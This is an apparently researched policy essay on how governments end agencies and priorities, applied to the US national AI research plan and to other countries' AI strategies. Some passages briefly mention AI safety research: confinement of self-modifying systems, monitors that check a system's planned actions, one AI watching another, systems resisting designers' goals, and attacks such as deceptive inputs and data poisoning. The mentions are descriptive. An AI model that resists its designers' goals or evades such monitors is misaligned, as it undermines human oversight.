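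The broadest evidence comes from *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010), which found that Congress commonly restructures and ends programmes and significantly changes their funding. The data covered all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. The funding data are especially useful because a study that records only when programmes start and end would not show that a programme had kept its name but lost most of its money. Carpenter and Lewis acknowledged this problem for agencies but left out those that survive in name only, arguing that such cases are rare and that deep budget cuts often lead to formal closure.

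Fewer scholars have studied when laws are repealed. The political scientist Jordan Ragusa applied event-history analysis to repeals of landmark US laws between 1951 and 2006, and later wrote a longer history of repeals with Nathaniel Birkhead. They found repeals most likely when a cohesive party returned to power after a long time in the minority.

### Opponents in power

Partisan turnover is the best-supported cause of endings. Lewis found that an agency's hazard of ending rose by about 67 percent when the president came from a different party than the one in office when the agency began. That would raise a 3 percent chance of ending in a given year to 5 percent. The hazard was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress as it was under divided government. When government is divided, an agency's defenders are more likely to hold at least one of the two, which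 makes the agency harder to close.

A change of majority in the House made no reliable difference on its own, but it had a large effect in combination with the other two. By Lewis's coefficients, when an agency was created under one party's unified control, its hazard of termination was nearly three times as high if the other party later won unified control as if its own party kept it. (Lewis's headline figure, a 236 percent increase, also includes the effect of unified government and seems to add percentages that the model would multiply.) Such agencies were about 20 percent less likely to survive ten years and 25 percent less likely to survive thirty.

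Berry and colleagues similarly found that a Congress was most likely to cut, transform or end programmes enacted by a Congress with a substantially different partisan make-up. UChicago News reports a spike in the number of programmes that ended in Ronald Reagan's first year as president.

The New Deal organizations are a counterexample. Democratic presidents and Congresses ended 83 percent of those that closed, while Reagan, who had promised to cut back the bureaucracy, ended none. Many were emergency bodies, and the eight relief organizations lasted only eight years on average, against 31 for the rest. A government can therefore end much of its own work if it never expected the work to last. This suggests that how officials first describe a programme may affect how hard it is to close.

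### Age, design and money

Anthony Downs, an economist who wrote about bureaucracy in the 1960s, argued that an agency is most vulnerable when it is new and becomes steadily safer as it builds support among its clients. Carpenter and Lewis instead expected the risk of closure to start low, rise as evidence about agencies comes in, and fall again once the worst ones have gone. They reasoned that politicians learn about an agency mainly from rare, visible failures, and wait for evidence before closing it because closure is costly and practically irreversible.

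The data fit this pattern better than Downs's. The chance of ending was clearly lower in an agency's first year than in its fifth, and lower again in several later years. Carpenter and Lewis are less certain about when the chance peaks. Their yearly estimates are highest at two and five years, but the peak is given as five years in the abstract and twelve in the conclusion. They also did not test the theory's requirement that closures follow scandals or failures. According to Glor, a study of German federal agencies by Adam, Bauer and Knill did link closures to a public perception that the organization had failed.

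In Lewis's data, agencies that Congress created by statute were terminated at about half the rate of those that the executive branch created on its own authority. A separate budget line, which Lewis used as a sign of size, made no significant difference. In later work, Lewis found that agencies also lasted longer if they stood outside existing departments, had leaders with fixed terms, and had limits on how many appointees could come from one party.

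Boin and colleagues tested these design features on the New Deal organizations and found that they mattered, but their effects changed as the organizations aged. The 25 organizations with a basis in law lasted 37 years on average, and the other 38 lasted 23. The gap partly reflects what each organization was for, since a government is less likely to write a law for something it expects to close in a few years.

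Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies are safer when deficits are high, but the effect is uncertain. By their estimate, a typical swing in the federal balance toward surplus, about $100 billion in 1995 dollars, raised the hazard of termination by roughly half. When they allowed for the number of new agencies created each year, the effect shrank, and in one of their three models it was no longer statistically significant. In surplus years, governments may create more large new agencies, which absorb old ones, as the Drug Enforcement Administration absorbed four. Closures were also more common when unemployment was high, which Carpenter and Lewis had not expected. Wars had a clearer effect and more than doubled the hazard, as presidents moved functions around to support the war effort.

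### Counting what accumulates

The number of agencies can grow even when governments end a large share of them. The US government created 426 agencies in Lewis's sample and ended 251 of them, so the number in existence rose by 175 in about half a century. Policies accumulate as long as governments adopt more than they abolish.

Other countries differ widely on this measure. The counts below come from Lewis for the United States and from Glor for the rest. Glor counts mergers, splits and major reorganizations as endings, and for Ireland even a change of name.

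| Bodies | Period | Created | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | 1946–1997 | 426 | 251 |
| German federal agencies | 1949–2006 | 140 | 22 |
| Canadian ministries | 1867–2010 | 117 | 85 |
| Irish government departments | 1959–2008 | 18 | 19 |
| Norwegian ministries | 1947–2010 | 9 | 24 |

German agencies look almost as durable as those Kaufman studied. Ireland is the most interesting case because its constitution limits the government to 15 ministers. Its governments kept creating departments, but the limit forced them to merge, rename or abolish about as many. Ireland had roughly 16 departments at a time and 19 endings in 49 years, a rate of about 2.5 percent a year. It is unclear how many of these endings meant dropping any work, since a department can be renamed and keep its old work.

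Adam and colleagues have done the main cross-national work on policies rather than organizations. They count the instruments a government uses and the items those instruments address. A tax on a pollutant and a ban on the same pollutant count as two policies on one item, and extending the tax to a second pollutant adds a third policy. The researchers studied social policy, environmental policy and "morality policy", which covers subjects such as gambling and prostitution. In all three fields, governments adopted more policies than they ended.

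The growth is easiest to understand in environmental policy, where developed democracies had few rules in the 1960s. It is harder to explain in social policy, because governments have spent decades trying to cut its cost. Adam and colleagues found that governments partly turned to rules that cost the treasury little, such as rent controls and minimum wages. Tight budgets may therefore change the type of policy a government adopts without reducing the number. Naming a research priority costs even less than adopting rules like these.

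This way of counting gives a minor rule the same weight as a major one. The totals show the amount of law that officials have to administer and evaluate, but they are weak evidence of where a government puts its effort.

### From agencies to research goals

Much of this research is possible only because governments keep good records of agencies. Most of the American studies rely on the United States Government Manual, whose *Federal Executive Agencies Terminated, Transferred, or Changed in Name* (2008) covers changes since March 4, 1933. A research goal has no staff to lay off, no office to close and no entry in such a register. If an agency stopped making awards under a goal that remained in the plan, an event-history analysis of the plan would still count the goal as active.

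Comparing editions of a plan also repeats Kaufman's mistake. A goal that an agency adopted in 2020 and abandoned in 2022 would appear in neither the 2019 nor the 2023 edition of the US plan. Measuring the real death rate of research goals would require following grant calls and agency programmes year by year.

Agency death rates offer a rough comparison for the headings. By the 2023 update, the seven original US headings had existed for about seven years and the eighth for four, which makes 53 heading-years. If headings ended at the 3.6 percent annual rate of postwar agencies, about two would have ended by then, and the chance of losing none would have been roughly one in seven. At Kaufman's rate, that chance would have been over 80 percent. All eight survived, which suggests that headings last longer than postwar agencies, but the evidence is far from conclusive.

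The survival of the headings is more surprising because each revision came under a president from the opposing party, which is one of the clearest dangers for agencies. A Democratic administration wrote the first edition with seven headings, and all seven survived the Republican revision in 2019. The eighth, which the Republican administration added that year, survived the Democratic revision in 2023. Broad headings probably avoid this danger because neither party sees them as the other's achievement, and few politicians campaign against long-term investment in AI research. A heading that one party associated with its opponents would be a better test of whether headings survive a change of party.

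Carpenter and Lewis's account of learning from failure is less likely to apply to research goals. Congress abolished the Federal Home Loan Bank Board in 1989 after the savings and loan crisis, when the institutions it regulated failed on a huge scale. A goal such as understanding the long-term risks of AI cannot fail so visibly. If no grant produces anything useful, officials can reasonably argue that the problem is hard and needs more work. Without visible failures to prompt a decision, there is little reason to expect the risk of a goal being dropped to peak after a few years, as the risk of termination does for agencies.

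The survival studies are a much better guide to the programmes under a heading. A grant programme with a hazard of 3 to 4 percent a year has roughly a 70 percent chance of lasting a decade, and a lower chance if its opponents take power. This estimate is uncertain for research programmes because Lewis excluded educational and research institutions from the sample. But if it is roughly right, and advocates win both a heading for AI safety and a grant programme under it, the programme will probably end first.

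## The United States AI research plan from 2016 to 2026

Judged by their headings alone, the three US plans for AI research have changed little since 2016. The National Science and Technology Council named seven strategies in *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016). The council's first update, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), kept all seven word for word and added an eighth. The 2023 edition kept those eight, reworded two slightly, and added a ninth.

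| | 2016 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Make long-term investments in AI research | Same | Adds "fundamental and responsible" before "AI research" |
| **2** | Develop effective methods for human-AI collaboration | Same | Same |
| **3** | Understand and address the ethical, legal, and societal implications of AI | Same | Same |
| **4** | Ensure the safety and security of AI systems | Same | Same |
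| **5** | Develop shared public datasets and environments for AI training and testing | Same | Same |
| **6** | Measure and evaluate AI technologies through standards and benchmarks | Same | "AI systems" replaces "AI technologies" |
| **7** | Better understand the national AI R&D workforce needs | Same | Same |
| **8** | None | Expand public-private partnerships to accelerate advances in AI | Same |
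| **9** | None | None | Establish a principled and coordinated approach to international collaboration in AI research |

Both new headings are about collaboration, and neither adds a research subject. Neither idea was entirely new. The introduction to the 2016 plan already included the question of whether industrial and international collaborations could advance US priorities. In his covering letter to the 2019 edition, Michael Kratsios, who now directs OSTP, described Strategy 8 as covering partnerships with universities, companies and international allies. Strategy 9 gave a separate heading to something Strategy 8 already included. Large language models, the biggest change in AI between 2019 and 2023, did not get a heading. The council discussed them under Strategy 1, in a passage on general-purpose systems.

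The council does not rank the strategies, and according to a note in the 2019 edition, their order does not indicate importance. Kratsios wrote that the plan set an expectation for the overall federal portfolio without defining specific research agendas for agencies. The council can keep a strategy on the list or remove it, but the format gives it no way to show that a strategy should get less effort than before.

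### How the council revised the text

A subcommittee of the council ordered the first plan in June 2016, and a task force from agencies such as NSF, the National Security Agency and NASA published it by October.

The first revision was slower and much more cautious. In September 2018 a federal coordination office published a Request for Information (RFI) asking the public whether and how the seven strategies merited "revision or replacement". Nearly 50 people and organizations replied, and by the National Science and Technology Council's account, none wanted a strategy removed. Agencies that conduct or fund AI research made their own assessments. The revised plan left the 2016 text almost unchanged, added a shaded box headed "2019 Update" at the top of each strategy, and acknowledged that some of the original details might be out of date.

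This is an unusually literal form of layering, and it made strategies harder to drop than to revise. Drafters could shift a strategy's emphasis by writing a box, but dropping one would have meant deleting several pages that their colleagues had agreed to reprint.

The second revision took 15 months and began in February 2022 with another RFI, which drew more than 60 responses. This time the drafters replaced the boxes with continuous text, some of it borrowed from the older editions. For example, they kept a 2016 sentence about the infrastructure that reproducible research requires, changing only a few words.

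One safety passage changed meaning when it was reused. The 2019 plan cautioned against the phrase "safety by design" because it might suggest that safety concerned only a system's designers. It called for researchers to consider safety throughout a system's life and, for that reason, to make it an important part of the research portfolio. The 2023 plan kept the point about the whole life of a system but cut the caution, and stated that "Safety by Design" must itself be an important part of the portfolio. The change may well be an accident of reuse, but it shows that wording can carry over into a new plan without its original meaning.

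In its 2023 evaluation, the National Science and Technology Council concluded that the 2019 strategies were "broadly" valid. This judgment covers the list as a whole, so a committee could reach it even if some members doubted one or two strategies, as long as nobody felt strongly enough to insist on a separate decision.

### What disappeared below the headings

The topic titles within each strategy changed much more than the strategy headings. The 2016 edition had 28 topics, the 2019 edition reprinted all of them, and the 2023 edition had 47. Of the original 28, 13 kept the same or nearly the same title in the 2023 edition, which merged two others into one and dropped the remaining 13 titles.

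| Strategy | Topics in 2016 and 2019 | Kept in 2023 | All topics in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Long-term research** | 9 | 6, and 2 merged into 1 | 10 |
| **2. Human-AI collaboration** | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| **3. Ethics, law and society** | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| **4. Safety and security** | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| **5. Data and computing** | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| **6. Standards and benchmarks** | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| **7. Workforce** | 0 | None to keep | 10 |
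| **8. Partnerships** | Not in 2016; 0 in 2019 | None to keep | 3 |
| **9. International collaboration** | Not in the plan | None to keep | 4 |

Most of the subjects whose titles disappeared are still in the plan. "Building trust" disappeared from the safety strategy, but a topic on trust between people and machines appeared under human-AI collaboration. Explainability moved from safety to ethics, and research on attacks continued under a shorter title.

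Perhaps four or five topics, about one in six of the original list, have no clear successor. "Human-like AI" disappeared, as did a topic on augmenting people through wearable and implanted devices, while "general-purpose AI" and "scalable AI systems" merged. Language processing is no longer a separate topic. The 2016 plan called for more research on noisy speech, strong accents and real-time dialogue, and illustrated the topic with the Pentagon research programme behind Siri, the iPhone's voice assistant.

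Language processing was most likely dropped because companies had taken it over. Since 2016 the council had aimed federal money at areas that industry was unlikely to fund, and Kratsios wrote in 2019 that the government must keep re-examining its priorities to avoid duplicating industry's investments. Whether industry already funds an area is a usable test for removing it as a priority. The test seems to have had some effect on the topics, but no heading has failed it, probably because the headings are so broad that industry can never cover everything under them.

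Strategy 3 lost a topic that safety researchers might now want back. Under "Designing architectures for ethical AI", the 2016 plan listed several ways to constrain a system's actions, including a two-tier design in which a separate monitor checks what the main system is about to do against law and ethics. By 2023 the strategy dealt mainly with how organizations and communities use AI, with bias, and with ways to govern the technology. The council dropped the topic at about the time researchers were taking up the idea of using one AI system to watch another, which has since become standard in research on controlling AI.

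The new topics include sustainable computing, shared large-scale computing, standards for auditing AI systems, and federated learning, in which devices train a shared model without pooling their data. The workforce strategy went from no separate topics to ten, the largest increase of any strategy.

Counting titles is crude, because a drafter who starts from a blank page will rename topics that have not changed. But even by the strict count, four or five topics were lost, so the council does remove topics when nobody has to announce it. No agency had to defend "human-like AI" in a committee of agency heads, and probably few people outside the writing team noticed it was gone.

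### The safety strategy in three editions

The heading of Strategy 4 has not changed since 2016, but the text under it has changed more than the text of any other original strategy, except perhaps the one on human-AI collaboration.

| | 2016 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approximate length, without boxed examples** | 800 words | 1,400 words | 1,100 words |
| **Share of the pages given to strategies** | 12% | 11% | 6% |
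| **Topics** | Explainability; trust; verification and validation; security against attacks; long-term safety and value alignment | The same five, below a new passage on robust and trustworthy systems | Building safe AI; securing AI |
| **Advanced systems** | Software that rewrites itself, with four lines of research | The same passage, plus a call for methods that keep pace with AI's capability | Existential risk from artificial general intelligence, with no specific lines of research |

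The National Science and Technology Council opened the 2016 version with four reasons why AI is hard to make safe. Systems meet more situations than anyone can test. Systems that keep learning after release may behave unpredictably. Programmers may specify goals that differ from the ones they intended. People react to machines in varied ways, which can affect safety. A footnote cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues had published a few months earlier.

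The passage on long-term safety was short but surprisingly specific. It concerned AI systems that might one day make large changes to their own software, and it named four things for researchers to develop:

- architectures that monitor whether a system still behaves consistently with its designers' original goals
- confinement strategies, which keep a system from being released during its evaluation
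- value learning, in which a system infers what its users want
- frameworks of values that a system provably cannot alter by modifying itself

The 2019 box added nearly 600 words. Much of it covered verification, safety metrics and the need to consider safety throughout a system's life, and about a third concerned attacks. By then, researchers had shown that attackers could use deceptive inputs to make a system do the wrong thing, corrupt its training data so that it learned the wrong thing, or make it reveal private data it had learned from. A list beside the box showed what agencies had started under Strategy 4 since 2016. The Transportation Department had issued guidance on automated vehicles. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, had announced two programmes on AI security, and DARPA one on defending AI systems against deception. The Defense Department had committed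 to leadership in military ethics and AI safety.

None of the programmes on that list dealt with self-modifying systems, confinement or value learning. Three years after all five topics entered the plan, agencies had set up programmes for the one that resembled cybersecurity, a field in which they already had staff, contractors and a clear mission. The list gives only examples, so there may have been smaller grants for long-term safety, but the drafters would have had good reason to mention any sizeable programme.

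The 2023 plan describes the long-term danger in much stronger terms than the 2016 plan, naming existential risk, but it replaces the four lines of research from 2016 with a general call for more research. Its section on safe AI does contain new and specific technical proposals, such as formal verification and testing methods for large systems made of many AI components. These would improve reliability in general, but the 2016 plan offers more ideas for research on AI systems that resist their designers' goals.

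The page shares are a rough measure of attention, since they depend on layout and on how many boxes the drafters included, but they suggest that safety received less attention in 2023. Strategy 4 took up about 6 percent of the strategy pages that year, half its share in 2016, even though most of the public comments on the revision touched on ethics or safety. The ethics strategy rose from about 8 to 11 percent, partly because explainability had moved there. Together the two fell slightly, from about 20 to 17 percent. By the test of reprioritization, the 2023 edition shifted attention from safety toward ethics, although the headings did not change.

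### What no removals in 15 chances can show

The council had 15 chances to drop a strategy, seven in 2019 and eight in 2023, and dropped none. That record is consistent with a removal rate of one in ten, or even considerably higher.

If each strategy has the same probability *p* of removal at each revision, and the decisions are independent, the probability of seeing no removals is (1 − *p*)¹⁵. If *p* were 18 percent, this would be 0.82¹⁵, or about 5 percent. At the usual 5 percent threshold, the record therefore rules out only removal rates above about 18 percent per revision. The revisions came about 3.3 years apart on average, so 18 percent per revision corresponds to about 6 percent a year. Postwar US agencies ended at a rate of less than 4 percent a year, so the record is compatible with strategies being removed at a higher rate than agencies ended.

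The decisions were not independent, which weakens the evidence further. In each revision, one committee considered the whole list at once, under one set of instructions. A committee told to update the plan is likely to keep every strategy, while one told to start again may drop several together. In the extreme case that all the strategies in a revision are kept or dropped together, the record contains two independent decisions instead of 15, and the upper limit rises to about 78 percent. If the 2019 revision is largely discounted because the drafters reprinted the old text, that leaves the eight decisions of 2023, and the limit would be 31 percent even if those were independent.

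A low rate of deletion is more likely than these limits suggest, because since 2021 the law has listed subjects that the plan must cover, and officials have little to gain from deleting a heading that costs nothing to keep. These reasons come from the law and the theory, and the count of 15 adds very little to them.

What would add more is a revision by people who wanted to start again, and the government announced one in 2025.

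### The plan that has not appeared

In April 2025, after President Trump returned to office and revoked the Biden administration's main executive order on AI, the federal office that coordinates computing research asked the public how to rewrite the 2023 edition of the plan. The earlier notices had asked for help with an update. Trump's officials regarded the 2023 edition as the previous administration's document, so this revision would have put more pressure on each strategy than either earlier revision did.

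In July 2025 the AI Action Plan repeated the intention. It recommends that OSTP lead a new research plan to guide federal investment (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025, reproduced by the policy archive AGORA). The recommendation appears in the section on AI models that anyone can download, and two other sections name priorities that the new plan should reflect.

One priority is research into new paradigms that would advance AI's capabilities. The Action Plan compares these to large language models, which changed the science of AI, and calls for the United States to make the next such breakthrough.

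The other is "fundamental advancements in AI interpretability, control, and robustness". The administration argued that engineers understand in general how large language models work but often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. This makes a model's behaviour hard to predict, and an unpredictable system is hard to use in defence or anywhere else that lives depend on it. The administration recommended a technology programme led by DARPA, with CAISI and NSF as partners, and a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, control over their use and security weaknesses. In a neighbouring section, it recommended that the Energy Department and NSF invest in testbeds, and that CAISI bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to share what they have learned about evaluating AI.

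The case for safety research here is that it makes powerful systems usable, above all for the military. Advocates worried about existential risk would justify it differently, but much of the work would be the same. Research on keeping AI systems under control resembles the 2016 plan's work on confinement and self-monitoring more than anything specific in the 2023 edition. A Republican administration has therefore revived some of the long-term agenda that the council wrote under Obama and cut under Biden.

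The Action Plan does not name any research priority that the new plan should drop, although it devotes a section to identifying regulations for agencies to revise or repeal. It makes both capability research and safety research priorities without indicating which should take precedence if money is short. The first agency responses also added to existing programmes. The American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2025) reported that NSF had promised more money for its AI institutes and a further stage of the National AI Research Resource. Both programmes predate the Action Plan.

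As of early December 2026, OSTP does not appear to have published the new research plan, which by law was due in May. The White House's science policy announcements from July through October 2026 include a set of science initiatives, an international declaration and more than $5 billion for the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research, but no new edition of the plan. The delay seems to have hindered the administration little, since it could set a major direction for AI research and commit billions of dollars to it while the plan meant to guide such investments was still the previous administration's 2023 edition.

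Stan's remark in August that OSTP still owed an AI plan seems to refer to the delayed research plan, but it may refer to another document. Stan was writing about the new National Security Science and Technology Strategy, which does not mention AI models with downloadable weights, and expected the AI plan to settle whether they counted as critical. Smith (2026), in *OSTP Issues National Security Science, Tech Strategy*, reported that OSTP and the National Security Council would produce technology-specific documents that the strategy calls for, and HSToday's *White House Strategy Sets National Security Tech Priorities for Federal R&D* also expected more detailed plans from the two bodies. An AI plan in that series would fit the context of Stan's article better, but the word "owes" fits the research plan better, since both a statute and the Action Plan call for it.

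The remark alone doesn't settle the question, so it is weak evidence that the research plan is late. The statutory deadline and the absence of any announcement are better evidence. The difference between the two documents matters because a national security document on AI would not have to cover the ethics, education and workforce subjects that the law requires of the research plan, and OSTP could publish one without deciding what to do with any of the nine strategies.

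### An official list that got shorter

A different White House list shows that OSTP can drop priorities. Since 2020 it has published a list of critical and emerging technologies, meaning those that matter for national security. The list had 19 areas in 2022, 18 in 2024 and 14 in August 2026. (Stan's article gives 15 for 2026, but the appendix that contains the list has 14, as HSToday and the trade news site MeriTalk also reported.)

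The 2024 revision mostly reorganized the list. *White House Tweaks List of Critical and Emerging Technologies* (Ambrose, 2024) reports that navigation and timing became a separate area, cybersecurity absorbed an older area on digital payments, and renewable and nuclear energy merged into one. The 2026 changes were much larger, as can be seen by comparing the 2024 list, reproduced in the University of Missouri System's *Critical and Emerging Technologies List*, with the appendix to the *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026).

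| Area in 2024 | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Gas turbine engines** | Dropped |
| **Human-machine interfaces** | Dropped as an area, though brain-computer interfaces and neurotechnologies appear under others |
| **Clean energy generation and storage** | Cut down to nuclear energy |
| **AI; autonomous systems and robotics** | Merged |
| **Engineering materials; manufacturing** | Merged |
| **The other eleven** | Kept, several under new names |

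The mergers reduced the list's content as well as its number of titles. The list had about 120 subfields in 2024 and has 87 in 2026. Sensing went from 14 subfields to four, losing entries for health, buildings and the environment.

Nuclear and renewable energy were separate areas in 2022, and the Biden administration merged them into clean energy in 2024. Trump's officials then kept the nuclear part and removed renewable generation, batteries, energy storage, grid technologies and carbon management. The seemingly administrative merger let them remove renewables by narrowing a heading instead of deleting one. Renewable energy is also a subject that one party associates with its opponents, and it was removed once that party took office. The nine AI strategies have not yet been tested in this way.

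The list was probably easier to cut than the research plan because no law specifies which technologies it must contain and because its definition became stricter. In 2024 it covered technologies "potentially significant" to national security, and the White House warned against reading it as a priority list for policy or funding. It served mainly as a reference, for example in deciding which foreign experts could get help with visas. The 2026 list covers technologies that are or may become critically important, and excludes those that are merely relevant or important. Agencies are now supposed to give each area a dedicated focus in their research.

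The list therefore became shorter at the same time as it began to place demands on agencies. In the main text of the strategy, the White House explains why it was selective: "Focused prioritization is what makes the strategy affordable as well as effective." The research plan has never obliged agencies to act on the priorities it lists, so nobody has had a reason to keep it short. One comparison can't establish that the new demands caused the cuts, since the change of president could explain most of the cuts by itself.

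The 2024 list had a subfield called "Technologies for improving AI safety, trust, security, and responsible use" and another, "AI assurance and assessment techniques", that covered testing. Neither is on the 2026 list, which has no AI subfield with "safety", "trust" or "responsible" in its name. It instead has "Interpretability and control" and "Adversarial robustness and AI security", which match the three research goals of the Action Plan. Security has carried over, and interpretability and control are more specific than safety was, but trust, responsible use and testing have no clear successors.

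Safety's share of the subfields barely changed, from two of ten in 2024 to two of twelve in 2026. But the 2026 list puts AI and autonomy in one area, so it now includes swarms, military command and control, and autonomous systems for air, sea, space and cyber operations. An agency told to focus on AI and autonomy can follow that instruction by working on any of the twelve.

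## How other governments have revised their AI strategies

The American list may have kept all its headings for reasons specific to the United States, such as the statute that names its subjects and the agencies that help write it. Singapore, the United Kingdom, Canada, the European Union and China have each published at least two AI strategies under quite different arrangements. Of the five, only Singapore based its latest strategy on its old list.

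These strategies are broader than the US research plan. Most cover skills, business adoption, computing and regulation as well as research, so their headings, which governments call pillars, enablers or objectives, correspond only loosely to the nine US strategies.

| | Earlier version | Latest version | What happened to the headings | Where safety is now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Singapore** | 2023, 10 enablers | May 2026, 10 enablers | All kept, one renamed | Same heading as before |
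| **United Kingdom** | 2021, 3 pillars | January 2025, 3 sections | Two continued, one demoted, one new | Part of the first section |
| **Canada** | 2022, 3 pillars | June 2026, 6 pillars | All three absorbed into new pillars | First pillar |
| **European Union** | 2021, 4 objectives | April 2025, 5 areas | Regrouped | Mostly in a separate law |
| **China** | 2017, 6 tasks | August 2025, 6 areas and 8 supports | New list beside the old one | One of the 8 supports, and separate regulations |

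### Revising a list or starting a new one

Drafters with the same opinions can keep more headings when they revise an old list than when they start a new one. Suppose an old strategy has ten headings, and each has a 60 percent chance that a drafter will argue for it, a 10 percent chance that one will argue against it, and a 30 percent chance that nobody will mention it. If the drafters revise the old list, a heading stays unless someone argues against it, so nine survive on average. If they start with a blank page, a heading needs someone to argue for it, so six survive on average.

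Starting again should therefore remove more headings. But the second group has left the four missing headings out of its new document without deciding to end them, and the old document may stay officially in force.

### Singapore kept all ten headings

The Singapore government (2026) published an update on May 20 to the strategy it had launched in December 2023. The update kept all ten "enablers" and renamed one, from Placemaking to Ecosystem Integration. For each enabler, officials described the 2023 goals, what had happened since, and one "refreshed priority". Changes under an unchanged heading are much easier to see in this format than in the US plan.

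| Enabler | Aim in 2023 | Refreshed priority in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Industry** | AI centres of excellence in companies and sectors | National missions in four sectors, and wider adoption |
| **Talent** | Top researchers and technical practitioners | Professionals in other fields who can also use AI, while keeping the first two groups |
| **Compute** | Much more computing power during a global shortage | Efficient AI, and enough computing within sustainability goals |
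| **Data** | More datasets and privacy technology | Datasets that help particular sectors change |
| **Placemaking, now Ecosystem Integration** | A physical space for the AI community | Collaboration across institutions, sectors and borders |

Most of these changes add to earlier priorities rather than replace them. Officials wrote of their earlier work on talent that "These efforts remain important" before naming the new group as the biggest shift since 2023. The renamed enabler still includes the physical space, which has expanded to a second site, and the government also plans an AI park. Compute comes closest to being narrowed, because the emphasis moved from quantity to efficiency, but the government is also adding another supercomputer. Singapore is merging its two workforce agencies into one, but the update keeps both the talent and capabilities headings.

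Adding Singapore's ten headings to the 15 American chances for removal gives 25 chances and no removals. If the decisions were independent, this would rule out removal rates above about 11 percent per revision, compared with 18 percent for the American record alone. If each list were kept or dropped as a whole, the limit would be about 63 percent.

Safety stayed under the Trusted Environment enabler, whose 2023 aim was to make AI systems reliable, resilient, safe and responsibly used. In 2026 the government added plans to invest in safety and security research and to make Singapore a regional hub for testing AI. Safety also appears under two other enablers. Responsible AI is one of the areas for new research centres, and the government counts its conferences on AI safety research priorities, the second held in May 2026, as international leadership. The one-sentence priority for Trusted Environment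 includes governance and "societal assurance" but not safety, so someone reading only the ten priorities would miss most of this work.

### The United Kingdom replaced its strategy

The UK Conservative government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) was a ten-year plan with three pillars: investing in the AI ecosystem, spreading the benefits across sectors and regions, and governing AI effectively. It listed 39 key actions under these pillars, some due within three, six or twelve months and others later. Three of them mentioned safety or catastrophic risks. Officials were to start scanning for future developments in AI safety, update guidance on ethics and safety in the public sector, and work with defence staff and researchers to understand how public bodies could "mitigate catastrophic risks".

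After Labour won the general election in July 2024, the technology secretary commissioned a new plan that same month from Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder, according to the ministerial statement in UK Parliament's *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025). The law firm Wiggin's *AI Opportunities Action Plan is published* reports that the government agreed with 47 of Clifford's 50 recommendations and partly agreed with or was already consulting on the other three. Behn had advised reformers to put an outsider in charge, and Clifford was at least outside the departments that had written the 2021 strategy.

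The new plan also has three parts: laying the foundations for AI, changing lives by adopting it, and securing the country's future with homegrown AI. The first two continue the first two pillars of 2021. The third heading is new, and governance no longer has one. Counting headings would not reveal this change, because both documents have three.

Governance became one of four subjects in the first section, after computing, data and skills. The UK government's progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026), describes safe and trusted AI as a precondition for growth and better public services. In 2021 the government had also aimed to protect the public and the country's "fundamental values". ITPro's *Public sector improvements, infrastructure investment, and AI pothole repairs* described the plan as a promise to focus more on opportunities than on risks.

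The UK demoted the heading that covered safety, but its public work on safety grew in the same period. In 2023, between the two plans, the government set up what is now the AI Security Institute. By January 2026 the institute had more than 100 researchers and had tested 30 frontier models, and the Labour government had given it £240 million.

The replacement document listed 50 actions, up from 39. Some of the new actions followed old ones that officials could finish. In 2021, for example, the government promised a review of the country's computing needs, and by 2026 it was expanding public computing capacity twentyfold.

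The old strategy does not seem to have formally ended either. In OECD's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a database entry from July 2026, an analyst calls the 2025 plan the UK's central AI strategy document. The same database still has an entry, OECD's *National AI Strategy*, for the 2021 strategy, which runs until 2031. A database entry is weak evidence that officials still use the strategy, but it fits the pattern of a new government writing a second document and leaving the first alone.

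Narrower strategies have followed these two. The government published an AI for Science Strategy in November 2025, and UKRI, the country's main public research funder, then set six priority areas for its AI investment, including "championing responsible and trustworthy AI". On research funding, UKRI's list is a closer counterpart to the US plan than either national strategy is, and the people who drafted those strategies do not directly control it.

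### Canada built a new list around old programmes

Canada published what many regard as the first national AI strategy in 2017. It centred on research and talent, and the 2022 version had three pillars: commercialization, standards, and talent and research. The Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published in June 2026, has six:

1. protecting Canadians and safeguarding democracy
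2. empowering Canadians
3. powering AI adoption for shared prosperity
4. building a sovereign AI foundation
5. scaling Canadian companies
6. building partnerships and alliances abroad

None of the 2022 pillars kept its name, but the work under all three continues. Standards are now part of the first pillar, where the government promises to renew funding for the Standards Council of Canada's AI programme. Commercialization is split between the third and fifth pillars. Talent and research are now one of three subjects in the fourth, although the government plans to raise the number of research chairs from 130 to nearly 200 and strengthen the three national AI institutes.

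AI Governance Tracker's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* concludes that the new strategy builds on the 2017 one without replacing it, and moves the focus from research and talent toward adoption, sovereignty and infrastructure. If that is right, Canada changed its priorities by adding new ones. Research probably makes up a smaller share of the strategy than before, even though the government promised more research chairs. The list of measures also makes the strategy look newer than it is, because it includes some that the government had already announced, according to Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty*.

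Safety had no pillar of its own in Canada's 2022 strategy, but it comes first in the opening pillar of the 2026 strategy, where officials call it the most fundamental form of trust. The government promised $50 million to expand the existing Canadian AI Safety Institute, the same amount as for a programme that helps artists and other creators use AI. The rest of the pillar covers privacy, online harms, elections and the certification of AI products. Officials could therefore do a great deal under this pillar without funding any research on controlling advanced AI systems.

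### New documents beside old ones in China and the European Union

China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan in 2017, aiming to make the country a global AI leader by 2030. In August 2025 it issued a directive on "AI Plus", its programme for spreading AI through the economy. Economic Information Daily's *Six Priorities and Eight Foundational Support Capabilities Highlighted* (2025) lists the directive's six areas as science and technology, industry, consumption, people's wellbeing, governance and global cooperation. The directive also calls for eight supporting capabilities and, in CSET's translation, a penetration rate above 70 percent for new smart devices and AI agents by 2027.

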